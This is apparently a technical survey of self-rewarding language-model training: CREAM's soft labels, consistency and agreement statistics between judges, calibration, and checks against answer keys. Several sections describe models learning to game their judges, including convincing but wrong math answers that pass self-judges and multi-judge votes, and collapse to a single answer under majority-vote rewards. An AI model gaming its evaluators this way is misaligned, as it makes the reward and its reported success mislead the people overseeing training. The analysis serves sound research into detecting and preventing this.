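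The regularized series may have higher consistency rates partly because regularization weakens the training signal. A model that changes little will rank answers much as its predecessor did, and one that learned nothing would have a consistency rate of 1.

### A rescaled column and a second 0.39

Wang and colleagues also report Spearman coefficients of 0.36 and 0.50 for the plain series, which look like moderate agreement. These can't be ordinary Spearman coefficients. For two rankings of five answers without ties, tau and Spearman's coefficient $\rho$ always satisfy

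$$-1\le 5\tau-4\rho\le 1.$$

The relation is linear, so it also holds for averages over prompts. If the average tau is −0.22, the average $\rho$ is at most $(1-1.1)/4=-0.025$, and if the average tau is −0.08, the average $\rho$ is at most 0.15.

The Spearman column makes sense if the researchers rescaled it to $(\rho+1)/2$, as they did with tau to get the consistency rate. Reversing that rescaling gives −0.28 and 0.00 for the plain series and 0.54 and 0.90 for the regularized one, all within the range possible given the tau values. The reported spread also fits. Random rankings of five answers have a standard deviation of 0.5 in $\rho$, which rescaling would halve to 0.25, and the paper reports 0.24 for the first plain comparison.

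An appendix lists consistency rates of 0.39, 0.92, 0.87, 0.89 and 0.81 for successive steps of CREAM. The first seems to contradict the 0.73 in the main results, but it probably describes an earlier comparison. According to the instructions that Wang and colleagues published with their code, the rate for training M1 into M2 comes from comparing M1 with M0, before any regularized training.

That comparison is also biased toward disagreement. M0 has no useful implicit reward relative to itself, because the ratio is 1 for every answer, so the method uses $\log\pi_0(y)$ as M0's score instead. M1's score is $\log\pi_1(y)-\log\pi_0(y)$. For a given $\log\pi_1(y)$, a higher $\log\pi_0(y)$ therefore raises M0's score and lowers M1's. If M0 gives each token of an answer a log-probability of −1.1 on average, and M1, which wrote the answers, gives −1.0, each additional token lowers M0's score by 1.1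 on average and raises M1's by 0.1.

| Answer | M0's score | M1's score |
|---|---|---|
| 100 tokens | −110 | 10 |
| 200 tokens | −220 | 20 |

M0's score is biased towards the short answer and M1's towards the long one, whatever their quality. The 0.39 in the appendix could therefore come from the formula rather than a change in judgment.

One mismatch remains. If the appendix's first rate compares M1 with M0, the next should compare M2 with M1 and equal 0.73, but it is 0.92, the figure for M3 against M2. The plain series' 0.39 could also be the comparison of M1 with M0 under another label, and then the formula might explain its below-chance value too. But the regularized series starts from the same M0 and M1, so its first comparison would then also have been 0.39. The plain series' 0.46 for M3 against M2 doesn't depend on how we resolve this, and it is close to what unrelated rankings would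 give.

### Two judges in one model

Zhou and colleagues ran three rounds of plain self-rewarding training on Mistral-7B. They used the additive rubric from *Self-Rewarding Language Models* and got about 3,600 preference pairs a round. They measured how often the model's implicit reward and its prompted judge preferred different answers, on new pairs and on the pairs from the last round of training.

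| Disagreement | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New pairs | 49.53% | 50.33% | 52.47% |
| Pairs just trained on | 50.00% | 48.61% | 48.29% |

With about 3,600 pairs, each figure has a standard error of about 0.8 points. On new pairs, the first two rounds are indistinguishable from chance, and the third is about three standard errors above it. The paired answers were the ones the prompted judge had scored furthest apart, so the disagreement isn't limited to pairs it scored close together.

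A model's implicit reward and its prompted judgment may respond to different features of an answer. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) argues that implicit rewards rely on superficial cues in individual tokens, whereas a prompted judge applies a rubric to the whole answer.

A prompted judge can also contradict itself. *TrustJudge* (2025) measures how often a judge's scores conflict with its own direct comparisons, and how often those comparisons are circular, for example when it prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (2026) reports that judges' verdicts on separate rules often conflict with their verdicts on the whole set. These contradictions show that at least one verdict is wrong, even when no one has labelled the answers.

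### What disagreement proves

Take pairs in which one answer really is better, and two judges that always pick one. When the judges disagree, exactly one of them is wrong. Let $d$ be the share of pairs on which they disagree and $J$, as before, the share on which both are wrong. Their error rates then add up to $d+2J$, so

$$\text{mean accuracy}=1-\frac{d}{2}-J.$$

$J$ can be anything from 0 to $1-d$, so the mean accuracy of the two judges lies between $d/2$ and $1-d/2$. At 50% disagreement, that range is 25% to 75%.

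| Judges compared | Disagreement | Possible mean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Plain, M2 and M1 | 61% | 30.5% to 69.5% |
| Plain, M3 and M2 | 54% | 27% to 73% |
| Regularized, M2 and M1 | 27% | 13.5% to 86.5% |
| Regularized, M3 and M2 | 8% | 4% to 96% |
| Prompted and implicit, round 1 | 49.5% | 24.8% to 75.2% |
| Prompted and implicit, round 3 | 52.5% | 26.2% to 73.8% |

High disagreement rules out high accuracy, but low disagreement rules out almost nothing.

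The upper limit assumes that the judges are never wrong about the same pair. If their errors are independent, their accuracies $a_1$ and $a_2$ satisfy

$$(2a_1-1)(2a_2-1)=1-2d.$$

At 50% disagreement the right-hand side is zero, so at least one of the judges is right only half the time. Above 50%, one of them must do worse than chance.

Shared errors strengthen the conclusion because they lower disagreement. If two judges tend to err on the same pairs and still disagree on half of all pairs, at least one is no better than chance. Both can beat chance only if their errors tend to fall on different pairs, for example because the prompted judge overrates long answers and the implicit reward overrates short ones.

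In some pairs, the two answers are equally good, so neither choice is correct. If the judges choose at random on those pairs, they disagree on half of them, and an overall disagreement rate of 50% still implies 50% on the remaining pairs. But opposite biases could make them disagree on every equally good pair. If 40% of the pairs were equally good and the judges disagreed on all of them, they would disagree on only 17% of the rest, and their mean accuracy there could be as high as 92%.

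### Poor earlier labels or a judge that did not improve

Zhou and colleagues suggest two reasons for the disagreement within their model. The more optimistic one is that the earlier labels were poor. On the pairs just trained on, the implicit reward may mostly repeat the previous round's labels. If so, the disagreement on those pairs is mainly between the old prompted judge and the new one, and a better judge would reject many of the old judge's labels. The other reason is that the prompted judge, which was not trained directly, did not improve as expected.

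Even the optimistic explanation implies that the loop trained on many wrong labels. The old and new judges disagreed on 48% to 50% of pairs, so their average accuracy on pairs with a right answer can't be more than about 76%. If the new judge was better, then the old judge, which supplied the labels, was right on at most about 76% of those pairs.

The judge also could not have improved very far before the last round. Two successive judges that are each right on 90% of pairs can disagree on at most 20%, so a judge that settled at high accuracy would start to agree with its predecessor on most pairs. But disagreement on the pairs just trained on fell by only 1.7 points over the three rounds. The paper's own benchmark test also suggests that judging did not improve, since the prompted judge was right only about half the time.

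Another possibility is that the implicit reward never learned the labels. In an experiment on grade-school mathematics, *Learning from Saturated Data* (2026) trained a small Qwen3 model with DPO on its own verdicts. The gap in implicit reward between winning and losing answers stayed near zero throughout training, but it grew steadily when a stronger model supplied the verdicts. The small model's verdicts were also poor by the stronger model's standard, as the Spearman correlation between the two models' rankings of the answers to each question averaged −0.20.

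If something similar happened with Mistral-7B, the implicit reward would order the trained pairs almost arbitrarily and disagree with the prompted judge on about half of them, even if the prompted judge had not changed. Zhou and colleagues could check this by reporting how often the implicit reward matches the original labels. They say the two are usually very close but give no figure.

### Why consistency is not accuracy

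A judge can't become more accurate without changing some of its earlier verdicts. To go from 60% to 80% accuracy, it has to change at least 20% of its verdicts, and it may change as many as 60% if it also makes new mistakes. The consistency rate between the two rounds would then be between 0.4 and 0.8. The range would be the same if accuracy fell from 80% to 60%, because the consistency rate doesn't depend on which judge came first. In the study of moral arguments, the self-judge became less consistent when the arguments swapped places, but its accuracy on the pairs it decided both times barely changed.

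Agreement is just as ambiguous, since two judges can make the same mistake. The regularized M3 and M2 agreed on 92% of pairs, although Wang and colleagues reported ranking accuracy of at most 70% in their own tests. If both models were 70% accurate on these pairs, both were wrong on 26% of them, compared with 9% if their errors had been independent. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* reports that a rule requiring approval from judges of three model families still accepted 55% of the wrong answers that one model had learned to make convincing.

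Agreement can still help to select training labels. On RewardBench, Zhou and colleagues found that labels were more accurate where the prompted judge and the implicit reward agreed than when they used either one alone. If the errors are independent, the accuracy on agreed pairs is

$$\frac{a_1a_2}{a_1a_2+(1-a_1)(1-a_2)}.$$

Judges with accuracies of 60% and 70% are right on 78% of the pairs where they agree. But if one judge is at chance and the other is at 70%, accuracy on the agreed pairs is still 70%, so keeping only those pairs discards half the data without improving accuracy.

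Zhou and colleagues also trained the two judges to agree, and agreement rose to a high level on both new and old pairs. But agreement is weaker evidence of accuracy once it is a training target, because the judges can reach it by adopting the same bias. The researchers added a term that rewards confident verdicts, to stop both judges from settling on 50% for every pair. Both judges could still confidently choose the longer answer, and the researchers used a separate length penalty against that bias.

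*Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* argues for using consistency as a reward in reasoning tasks. It reports that the intermediate steps of correct solutions tend to converge on the solution's final answer and seldom drift toward other candidate answers. On several reasoning benchmarks, models trained with this reward matched or beat models trained with supervised rewards.

Agreement between final answers in mathematics can be more informative than agreement between pairwise verdicts. A mathematics problem usually has one right answer and many wrong ones, so independent errors rarely coincide. Suppose two independent attempts are each right 60% of the time, and wrong attempts are spread evenly over ten wrong answers. When the attempts agree, they are right 96% of the time. A pairwise verdict can be wrong in only one way, so two wrong verdicts always match. Two independent judges with the same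 60% accuracy are therefore right on only 69% of the pairs where they agree.

Agreement with an outside evaluator seems to be a better guide to whether self-training will work. In *Understanding and Mitigating the Fragility of Self-Rewarding Optimization*, Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found that a self-judge's agreement with GPT-5 on the model's current answers broadly tracked whether self-training improved the model or made it collapse. They also found that models trained with CREAM could collapse.

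## Overconfident labels and worsening rankings

In 2024, Wang and colleagues attributed the decline of some self-rewarding models to pairs of nearly equal answers. Training treats the model's choice between them as certain, which turns a very slight preference into a firm one. Their method, CREAM, softens the labels to prevent this.

### How a slight preference becomes a firm one

For two answers $y$ and $y'$ to the same prompt, let

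$$x=\beta\,g(y)-\beta\,g(y'),$$

where $g$ is the log-ratio from the DPO loss. The number $x$ is the gap between the two implicit rewards, and $\sigma(x)$ is the probability that the model implicitly gives to $y$ being the better answer.

Suppose $\sigma(x)=0.52$, and $y$ is longer than $y'$ but no better. The model labels $y$ the winner because $y$ has the higher implicit reward. Wang and colleagues show that the label chosen this way always has the lower DPO loss under the current model (here 0.65, against 0.73 for the reverse label).

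The label doesn't record how close the choice was, so a pair at 0.52 gets the same label as a pair at 0.99. Training then raises $x$ at a rate proportional to $1-\sigma(x)$. For the pair at 0.52, this factor starts at 0.48 and stays positive however sure the model becomes. If training takes $\sigma(x)$ to 0.8, the model favours $y$ by four to one, though it has learned nothing new about either answer's quality.

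The next round uses new answers, so the verdict on this pair matters less than the feature that decided it, in this case length. A new pair that differs in length may start at 0.6 instead of 0.52, and training then pushes that number higher.

The drift depends on the model always choosing the likelier winner. If it drew its labels at random, with a 52% chance of picking $y$, the average push on $x$ would be $0.52\times0.48-0.48\times0.52=0$, so the preference would not drift. When the model always chooses $y$, a 52% preference for longer answers produces training data in which the longer answer wins every such pair.

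Wang and colleagues prove that alternating between labelling and training converges, because each step lowers the loss. But a low loss only means that the model's predictions match its own labels. The proof also assumes that the answers are fixed, whereas the loop samples new ones each round.

The loop has some protection against near-ties because it pairs the answers with the highest and lowest implicit rewards out of five. A near-tie enters training only when all five rewards are close together. The paper doesn't report how often that happened, so the mechanism is plausible but the size of its effect is unknown.

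### What softer labels do

CREAM trains on each pair in both orders at once, with unequal weights:

$$C\cdot L(z)+(1-C)\cdot L(1-z)=-C\log\sigma(x)-(1-C)\log\big(1-\sigma(x)\big).$$

Here $L(z)$ is the DPO loss with the model's own label, $L(1-z)$ is the loss with the label reversed, and $x$ is now the winner's implicit reward minus the loser's. Training changes $x$ in proportion to $C-\sigma(x)$. With $C=1$ this is ordinary DPO.

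| Current preference, $\sigma(x)$ | Push when $C=1$ | Push when $C=0.6$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.52 | +0.48 | +0.08 |
| 0.60 | +0.40 | 0 |
| 0.80 | +0.20 | −0.20 |
| 0.95 | +0.05 | −0.35 |

With $C=0.6$, training strengthens the preference only until it reaches 60%, and weakens any preference already above that. With $C=1$, training never stops strengthening the preference.

Giving each pair less weight would not have this effect. Multiplying the ordinary loss by 0.6 makes each update smaller, but every update still moves the model towards certainty. When Wang and colleagues tried several such weights, the best average task accuracy after two rounds of self-training was 81.32%, compared with 83.37% for CREAM.

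The researchers derive $C$ from a penalty of strength $\lambda$ that pulls $\sigma(x)$ towards 0.5:

$$C=\frac{1+\lambda}{1+2\lambda}.$$

Without the penalty, $\lambda=0$ and the weight is 1. The paper prints 0 instead, probably because its proof uses the same symbol for the weight on the reversed label, $\lambda/(1+2\lambda)$.

In practice, CREAM sets $C$ to the consistency rate between the current model and its predecessor, averaged over all prompts, instead of calculating it from this formula. The derivation equates that rate with $1-\lambda$, which nearly matches the formula when $\lambda$ is small. But in the first round of self-training, the consistency rate was 0.39, which corresponds to $\lambda=0.61$, and the formula gives $C=0.73$ for that $\lambda$.

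A weight of 0.39 is also below 0.5, the lowest value the formula can produce with any positive penalty. It gives the reversed label more weight than the model's own label, so training pulled the model slightly towards the answers it had ranked last. Average task accuracy nevertheless rose from 80.24% to 81.72% in that round.

The weight in the second round was 0.92. If the labels were right at most 70% of the time, as in Wang and colleagues' ranking tests, a weight that matched their accuracy would have been 0.7 or less, so even the softened labels were probably too confident.

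CREAM also applies the same weight to every pair in a round, so it doesn't single out the close pairs thought to cause the problem. A variant that used each prompt's own consistency rate should have singled them out, but it reached only 82.24% after two rounds, compared with 83.37% for the standard version. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to noise, since each prompt's rate comes from only five answers. CREAM's gains show that softer labels helped on average, but they are weaker evidence that close pairs caused the original problem.

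### Overconfident labels and calibration error

The labels' overconfidence in this argument is inferred from how DPO uses them, not measured. The usual measure, expected calibration error, groups verdicts by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy, weighting each group by its size. For example, a group with 90% confidence and 70% accuracy has a gap of 0.20. Wang and colleagues don't report this error for any round.

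No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have measured how a self-judge's calibration changes from one round of self-training to the next. The closest evidence comes from three different settings.

*Beyond Accuracy* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested two models, of 7 and 8 billion parameters, that repeatedly reviewed and revised their own answers to multiple-choice questions. Calibration error rose over the rounds, and by the fifth round high-confidence answers were less often correct. Calibrating the models before they began revising did not prevent this. However, the rounds consisted mostly of prompting rather than training, and the study measured confidence in the answers themselves rather than in comparisons between pairs of answers.

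Outside labels can make self-assessment more accurate. Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evaluation Is Already There*, asked a 4-billion-parameter model to predict the scores that GPT-5.4 would give its answers. The untrained model did better than chance, but its predictions were noisy and often overconfident. After 15 cycles of training, its average error fell by 0.25 to 0.66 points on a 0-to-9 scale, depending on the benchmark. GPT-5.4 supplied the correct scores throughout, which a self-rewarding loop cannot obtain.

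In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) tracked calibration while a small model trained on mathematics problems, but their judge was a separate 27-billion-parameter model that their company had built and that stayed frozen. Over 25,600 of the small model's answers, the judge was slightly underconfident, with a calibration error of 0.074. When the small model trained only on problems it usually failed, the judge gave the answers an average 28% chance of being correct, but only 17% were, and the calibration error rose to 0.11.

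A judge can therefore become overconfident without changing, because the answers get harder to judge. In self-rewarding training, both the judge and the answers change. Agnihotri and Kapoor note that DeepSeek-V4, a large recent model, serves as its own reward model during training, and that its developers don't report whether the scores it gives are calibrated.

### Accuracy on RewardBench

Wang and colleagues tested whether their self-judges ranked answers correctly, using RewardBench and pairs of the model's own answers for which they knew the right order. CREAM ranked more pairs correctly than plain self-rewarding training did on both tests, but its accuracy was no higher than 70%.

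Zhou and colleagues also used RewardBench, with two versions of Mistral-7B under plain self-rewarding training. The prompted judge was right on about 60% of pairs when training started from Mistral-7B-Instruct, which had already been through instruction training, but on about 50%, no better than guessing, when it started from the base model. The base model's implicit reward was more accurate than its prompted judge and produced better training labels. After three rounds, the length-controlled win rate was 14.15% with implicit-reward labels and 10.74% with prompted ones.

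The clearest report of worsening judgment concerns Mistral-7B-Instruct. Zhou and colleagues measured its accuracy on the RewardBench pairs where the prompted judge and the implicit reward ranked the same answer higher. This accuracy fell gradually over rounds of plain self-rewarding training, but rose when they trained the two judges to agree.

These figures exclude every pair for which a method gave no usable verdict, including ties. Zhou and colleagues argue that this is the right subset to test because only pairs with a verdict enter training. But accuracy can then change simply because different pairs are counted.

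When ties are excluded, a judge's measured accuracy can rise even though it orders no pair better than before. Suppose half the pairs are easy and the judge gets 90% of them right, while it guesses on the other half. Its accuracy is 70%. If it starts to give equal scores on half of the hard pairs, those pairs are excluded and its accuracy rises to 77%. If it later stopped giving those ties, its accuracy would appear to fall. Measuring accuracy only where two judges agree excludes further pairs, and the pairs that remain also differ from round to round.

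The comparison between training methods has a similar weakness. Under consistency training, the prompted judge compared two answers directly, and the researchers averaged its verdicts over two prompts and both answer orders. The plain judge scored single answers with one rubric. This difference in format may partly explain why the plain judge was less accurate. It doesn't explain why accuracy fell in one series and rose in the other, since each series kept its own format throughout. However, the researchers added a length penalty to the consistency-trained version in its second round, which may have contributed to the rise.

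### Five rounds of self-training

Wang and colleagues ran most of their experiments for two rounds of self-training but continued one Llama 3 series for three more. They call this six iterations because they count the initial supervised training, which produced M1. The scores below are averages over five benchmarks: three on science, one on social situations, and GSM8K, which tests grade-school mathematics.

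| Model | Plain | Regularized (CREAM) | Plain, GSM8K only | Regularized, GSM8K only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M1 | 80.24% | 80.24% | 78.39% | 78.39% |
| M2 | 80.99% | 81.72% | 78.01% | 81.04% |
| M3 | 80.71% | 83.37% | 77.48% | 81.73% |
| M4 | 79.32% | 83.65% | 75.83% | 82.26% |
| M5 | 75.55% | 83.08% | 64.22% | 81.73% |
| M6 | 68.59% | 82.73% | 59.29% | 82.49% |

Plain self-rewarding training helped slightly in its first round, but average accuracy then fell by 0.3 points, 1.4, 3.8 and 7.0. The first fall is too small to distinguish from chance, since the standard error of each average is roughly half a point for test sets of the usual size. The last two are far too large to be due to chance. The regularized series peaked at M4 and lost less than one point afterwards.

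The explanation predicts an accelerating decline, because each model labels the data for the next. A study that stopped at M3 would have found almost no harm, so the short series in most papers can't rule out a later collapse.

Reusing prompts could also have contributed. Each round trained on about 9,600 prompts from a pool of about 21,000, so the later rounds probably repeated some. But repetition alone probably isn't the cause, because the regularized series used about as many prompts per round and stayed stable.

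Weaker starting models declined sooner. With Llama 2 7B, the average fell from 49.35% at M1 to 40.08% at M3 under plain training, but rose to 50.51% with CREAM. With Llama 2 13B, it fell from 55.41% to 49.33% under plain training and rose to 57.46% with CREAM. The researchers report no repeated runs, so the variation between runs is unknown.

### Why task scores are indirect evidence about judging

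These benchmarks measure the model's answers, which can get worse even if its judgment stays equally accurate. For example, a judge that is wrong on 40% of pairs in every round keeps adding wrong labels to the training data, and the resulting errors can accumulate in the model's answers.

Answers can also get worse under a better judge. Wang and colleagues ran a version of the loop in which an external reward model ranked the answers with help from the benchmarks' correct labels. Llama 3's average score still fell from 83.09% to 82.12% in the second round. Its GSM8K score fell from 80.82% to 76.04%, a larger drop than in the same round of plain self-rewarding training. The external judge had not changed, so some other part of the training must have caused the decline.

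Conversely, judgment can worsen while task scores barely change. While Mistral-7B-Instruct's accuracy fell on the RewardBench pairs where its two judges agreed, its GSM8K score went from 49.43% to 49.81% over three rounds. Its score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, went from 59.69% to 59.48%. Zhou and colleagues attribute this stability to gentle training on prompts that had little in common with those tests.

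Win rates are no more reliable as a measure of how accurately a model judges. The same model's raw win rate against GPT-4 Turbo rose from 16.14% to 28.44%, but its answers also became 85% longer. After correction for length, the win rate rose from 23.52% to 26.74% in the first round and then fell to 24.01%.

The contrast between the plain and regularized series is better evidence, since both started from the same model and differed mainly in the loss. It suggests that hard labels caused much of the collapse. But softer labels both reduce the influence of wrong labels and limit how far training moves the model. Wang and colleagues also tried a version that helps separate these effects, keeping hard labels but adding a penalty on large changes in the answers' relative probabilities. It scored 81.81% at M3, compared with 80.71% for plain training and 83.37% for CREAM. The penalty thus produced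 about two-fifths of CREAM's gain over plain training in this comparison, without any estimate of which labels were reliable.

A direct test would be to give M1 to M6 the same labelled pairs and report each model's accuracy. If accuracy fell before the task scores did, worsening judgment would be a likely cause of the collapse. If accuracy stayed level, the more likely cause would be accumulated errors from a judge that was never accurate enough.

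### From small models to large prompted judges

The five-round collapse occurred in a model with about 8 billion parameters that labelled its data by implicit reward. It may not occur in a large model that judges by a rubric, for several reasons.

An implicit reward almost never gives two answers exactly the same value, so nearly every prompt produces a training pair, however close the answers are. A prompted judge can give two answers the same score, and tied answers are left out of the training pairs, so there is less pressure to choose between equally good answers. Averaged scores can still separate two answers by a fraction of a point, though.

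The first step of the mechanism also depends on using the implicit reward to supply the labels, because each label then matches what the model already prefers. A prompted judge can instead pick the answer that the implicit reward ranks lower, as it did on about half the pairs in Zhou and colleagues' experiment. Training on such a pair has to reverse the model's existing preference before it can strengthen a new one. Training on a biased prompted judge's labels can still pass the bias on to the model, but through a different mechanism.

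Model size also matters, because small models make poor prompted judges. When Wang and colleagues used a prompted judge with Llama 3, average task accuracy fell from 80.24% to 77.62% in the first round, whereas implicit-reward labels raised it. CREAM's softer labels limited the damage but produced no clear gain, and accuracy was 80.59% after two rounds. These results are weak evidence about larger models, whose verdicts may be much more accurate from the start.

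The large prompted judges in *Self-Rewarding Language Models* and *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* showed no comparable decline, but both series ended before the point where Llama 3's task scores fell most sharply.

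## Tests against known correct answers

When a mathematics problem has a single numerical answer, researchers can check a model's current answers with very little effort. A program compares each final answer with an answer key withheld from both the self-judge and the training process. Unlike a fixed test set, this check uses the model's new answers in each round.

### A pass rate of 94% and an accuracy of 20%

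*More Convincing, Not More Correct* used a hidden answer key to check how accurately models judge their own answers to GSM8K's grade-school math problems. The main experiment trained Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model from Alibaba, for two rounds. In each round, the model wrote four answers to each of 128 problems and scored every answer for correctness from 0 to 1, with 0.5 or higher counting as a pass. DPO then trained the model to prefer answers that had passed over answers to the same problem that had failed. The study ran the experiment three times and tested the models on 1,319 separate problems.

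| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Answers the judge passed | 71.6% | 93.8% |
| Answers that matched the key | 20.9% | 20.2% |
| Highest possible agreement between judge and key | 49% | 26% |

The last row follows from the other two. Let $p$ be the pass rate, $a$ the true accuracy, $F$ the share of all answers that are wrong but pass, and $M$ the share that are right but fail. The judge passes the right answers except for $M$, plus the wrong answers in $F$, so $p=a-M+F$. The judge disagrees with the key on $F+M$ of the answers, which can't be less than $|F-M|=|p-a|$. Therefore

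$$\text{agreement}=1-F-M\le 1-|p-a|.$$

Actual agreement was close to this limit. In the run with the most detailed figures, the judge passed 96% of right answers both before and after training, but the share of wrong answers it passed rose from 65% to 91%, so its agreement with the key fell from about 48% to 27%. A judge that failed every answer would have agreed with the key about 80% of the time.

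We can also convert these rates into pairwise agreement by pairing a random right answer with a random wrong one and giving half credit when both get the same verdict. By this measure, the judge's score falls from 66% to 53%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

When the study continued for five rounds, the pass rate stayed near 90%, and accuracy on a sample of 128 problems didn't change significantly.

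### How training selects for the judge's mistakes

Before training, most of the answers that passed were wrong. If the training answers were like the test answers, about 72% of those that passed and 97% of those that failed were wrong. If we also ignore any similarity between answers to the same problem, the training pairs would divide as follows.

| Winner | Loser | Share of pairs |
|---|---|---|
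| Wrong | Wrong | 70% |
| Right | Wrong | 27% |
| Wrong | Right | 2% |
| Right | Right | 1% |

Among these pairs, when exactly one answer was right, the label was correct 93% of the time. (The 66% above is lower because it includes pairs with the same verdict on both answers, which the loop doesn't use.) But most of the training came from pairs in which both answers were wrong, and those could teach the model only what kind of wrong answer the judge accepts. A test restricted to pairs with one right answer would leave them out and make the judge look excellent.

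The study then had the original, untrained model judge the answers from before and after training. On a sample of 128 problems, the share of wrong answers it accepted as correct rose from 65% to 89%. For an 8-billion-parameter model, the share rose from 44% to 93%. The original model doesn't change, so its accuracy on any fixed test set would stay the same, and its accuracy on current answers fell entirely because the answers had changed.

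The wrong answers that passed were shorter on average after training, so a growing preference for length doesn't explain the result. They were neatly laid out but contained arithmetic errors. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026), which trained small models against other models acting as judges, gives an example. In one problem, Peter drew 3 more pictures than Randy, and Quincy drew 20 more than Peter. A strong judge accepted an answer that correctly worked out that they drew 5, 8 and 28 pictures but gave the total as 31 instead of 41.

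Both studies also trained models with the answer key as the reward. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, this raised accuracy by about 3 points and barely changed the gap between the judge's pass rate and accuracy. In the matching comparison, training on the judge's verdicts raised the pass rate by 14 points without improving accuracy. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, training on the answer key raised one model's accuracy by 5.4 points (95% confidence interval 1.3 to 9.6), but a smaller model had no detectable gain. Flat accuracy alone doesn't prove that the judge is at fault, because some models learn little in the time available even from perfect labels.

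Selecting among outputs can produce the same gap without any training. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Qwen3-1.7B wrote 16 solutions to each of 120 programming problems and judged them itself, while hidden unit tests checked whether they were correct. With one solution per problem, the judge's pass rate exceeded the true success rate by 20 percentage points. When the judge picked the solution it preferred from the 16, the gap grew to 59 points, while the true success rate rose only from 27% to 29%.

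### When the gap is small

The judge can't overstate accuracy by more than the share of answers that are wrong, since $p-a\le 1-a$. The main experiment deliberately kept accuracy low by making the model answer in a format that suppressed its reasoning. When Qwen3 models could reason step by step, they got 76% to 88% of problems right, and the judge overstated accuracy by only 9 to 13 points after self-training.

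Agreement therefore fell to 27% on problems the model mostly can't solve under the conditions of the experiment. Even when allowed to reason, the judge passed 54% of the remaining wrong answers after training on one related test, though that figure comes from a single run.

The outcome can also vary between runs. In three of the study's five runs with Gemma 3 12B, a model from Google, the pass rate rose by 16 to 21 points while accuracy stayed near 24%. In the other two, the pass rate didn't rise, so a single run could have shown either result.

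### Other judges make the same mistakes

The study gave Qwen3-4B's answers to other judges that were not used to train it. The pairwise scores below use the same half-credit calculation as before.

| Judge | Wrong answers passed | Pairwise score |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (self-judge) | 65% → 91% | 66% → 53% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48% → 57% | 64% → 54% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 76% → 92% | 60% → 53% |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% → 77% | 69% → 58% |

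After training, the self-judge and Gemma each passed more than 90% of the wrong answers, so at least 82% of the wrong answers must have passed both. Their agreement would therefore not be evidence of accuracy.

Requiring several judges to approve an answer didn't solve the problem either. When the study used unanimous approval by Qwen, Llama and Gemma as the training reward, the share of wrong answers that all three passed rose from 41% to 73%. Qwen3-14B, which wasn't used in the reward, also passed more of the wrong answers (85%, up from 56%). The trained model was making errors that many models overlook, rather than errors that only one judge misses.

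### Solving the problem before judging the answer

The most effective remedy was to make the judge write down its own solution first and pass only answers that matched it. The judge then passed 1.2% of wrong answers, compared with 71.9% when it was only told to recompute the result. Hiding the model's answer until the judge had solved the problem worked equally well.

If the judge solves the problem independently, it can pass a wrong answer only by making the same mistake. The share of wrong answers it passes therefore can't exceed its own error rate on those problems. Here the judge solved about 93% of the problems, so the limit was about 7%. In three new training runs that used this kind of verdict as the reward, the judge passed none of roughly 380 wrong answers, but the model's accuracy at mathematics still didn't improve.

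The judge had a large advantage in this experiment. It got most problems right, while the model in training got about a fifth right with its reasoning suppressed by the answer format. In an ordinary self-training loop, the judge and the model would find the same problems difficult, and their mistakes would coincide more often. On the programming problems, having the judge commit to its own solution first reduced the gap from 38 to 23 points for an 8-billion-parameter judge, but increased it from 59 to 64 points for a 1.7-billion-parameter judge, whose own solutions were mostly wrong.

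### Majority votes as labels

Labels can also be produced without an answer key by having the model solve each problem many times and treating its most common final answer as correct. Training then rewards answers that match that label. The model never evaluates an answer in this method, and the label only records which answer the model produces most often. The accuracy of these labels can therefore change for different reasons than the accuracy of the model's judgments of its own answers.

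Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, trained a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model on labels chosen by a vote among 32 of its own answers to each problem. At first, its test accuracy rose about as fast as it did when trained on true labels. On a set of difficult competition problems, accuracy peaked after about 400 to 600 training steps and then collapsed, while the reward jumped. The model had learned to give almost the same final answer to every problem, which made the votes unanimous and the labels nearly useless.

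*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes a model that correctly calculated that a solution needed 68.4 grams of sucrose and, on another problem, derived the right formula for the maximum speed of a wheel. It gave 0 as the final answer to both and earned the full reward because its other attempts also ended in 0. Such a collapse can make the labels useless, but *Co-rewarding* (2025) reports that it barely affects scores on other tasks, perhaps because the model's reasoning stays largely intact.

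Shafayat and colleagues found that training was more stable, and performance about as good, when the original model supplied all the labels in advance. With fixed labels, the model can't increase its reward by making its votes agree. Training on only the easiest third of the problems also delayed the collapse, and the researchers could tell when to stop training by using a small set of problems with known correct answers.

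Other studies report the accuracy of voted labels from round to round. *R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a model creates its own training problems and learns from them. According to VentureBeat, the accuracy of its voted labels, measured against a stronger language model's answers, fell from 79% in the first round to 63% by the third. In *AERO* (2026), where the problems also got harder, the accuracy of voted labels had fallen to 35.06% by the fifth round. Labels corrected through further reasoning were more accurate, but their accuracy fell too.

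By contrast, *Easy Samples Are All You Need* (2026) found that label accuracy rose steadily over three rounds. Its problems came from an existing unlabelled pool, with no harder ones invented each round, and it also used some labelled data. The falls in accuracy in the other two studies may therefore be due to harder problems rather than weaker models.

### The self-confirming loop

Majority voting makes a confident mistake especially harmful because it rewards every answer that shares the mistake. In *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop*, Tan, Yuan and colleagues (2025) separate this problem into three measurable parts. They compare the reward $r_i$ for each of $G$ answers with the correct reward $r_i^*$, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and with $\tilde r_i$, the reward that the model's own answers alone would produce.

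$$\text{noise}=\frac{1}{G}\sum_i|r_i-r_i^*|,\qquad \text{coupling}=1-\frac{1}{G}\sum_i|r_i-\tilde r_i|$$

$$\text{skew}=\frac{\text{reward missing from right answers}}{\text{reward given to wrong answers}}-\frac{a}{1-a}$$

Noise is the average error in the reward. Coupling measures how closely the reward follows the model's own judgment. Skew compares the two directions of error with what we would expect if errors were equally common for right and wrong answers. A negative skew means the reward errs in favor of wrong answers.

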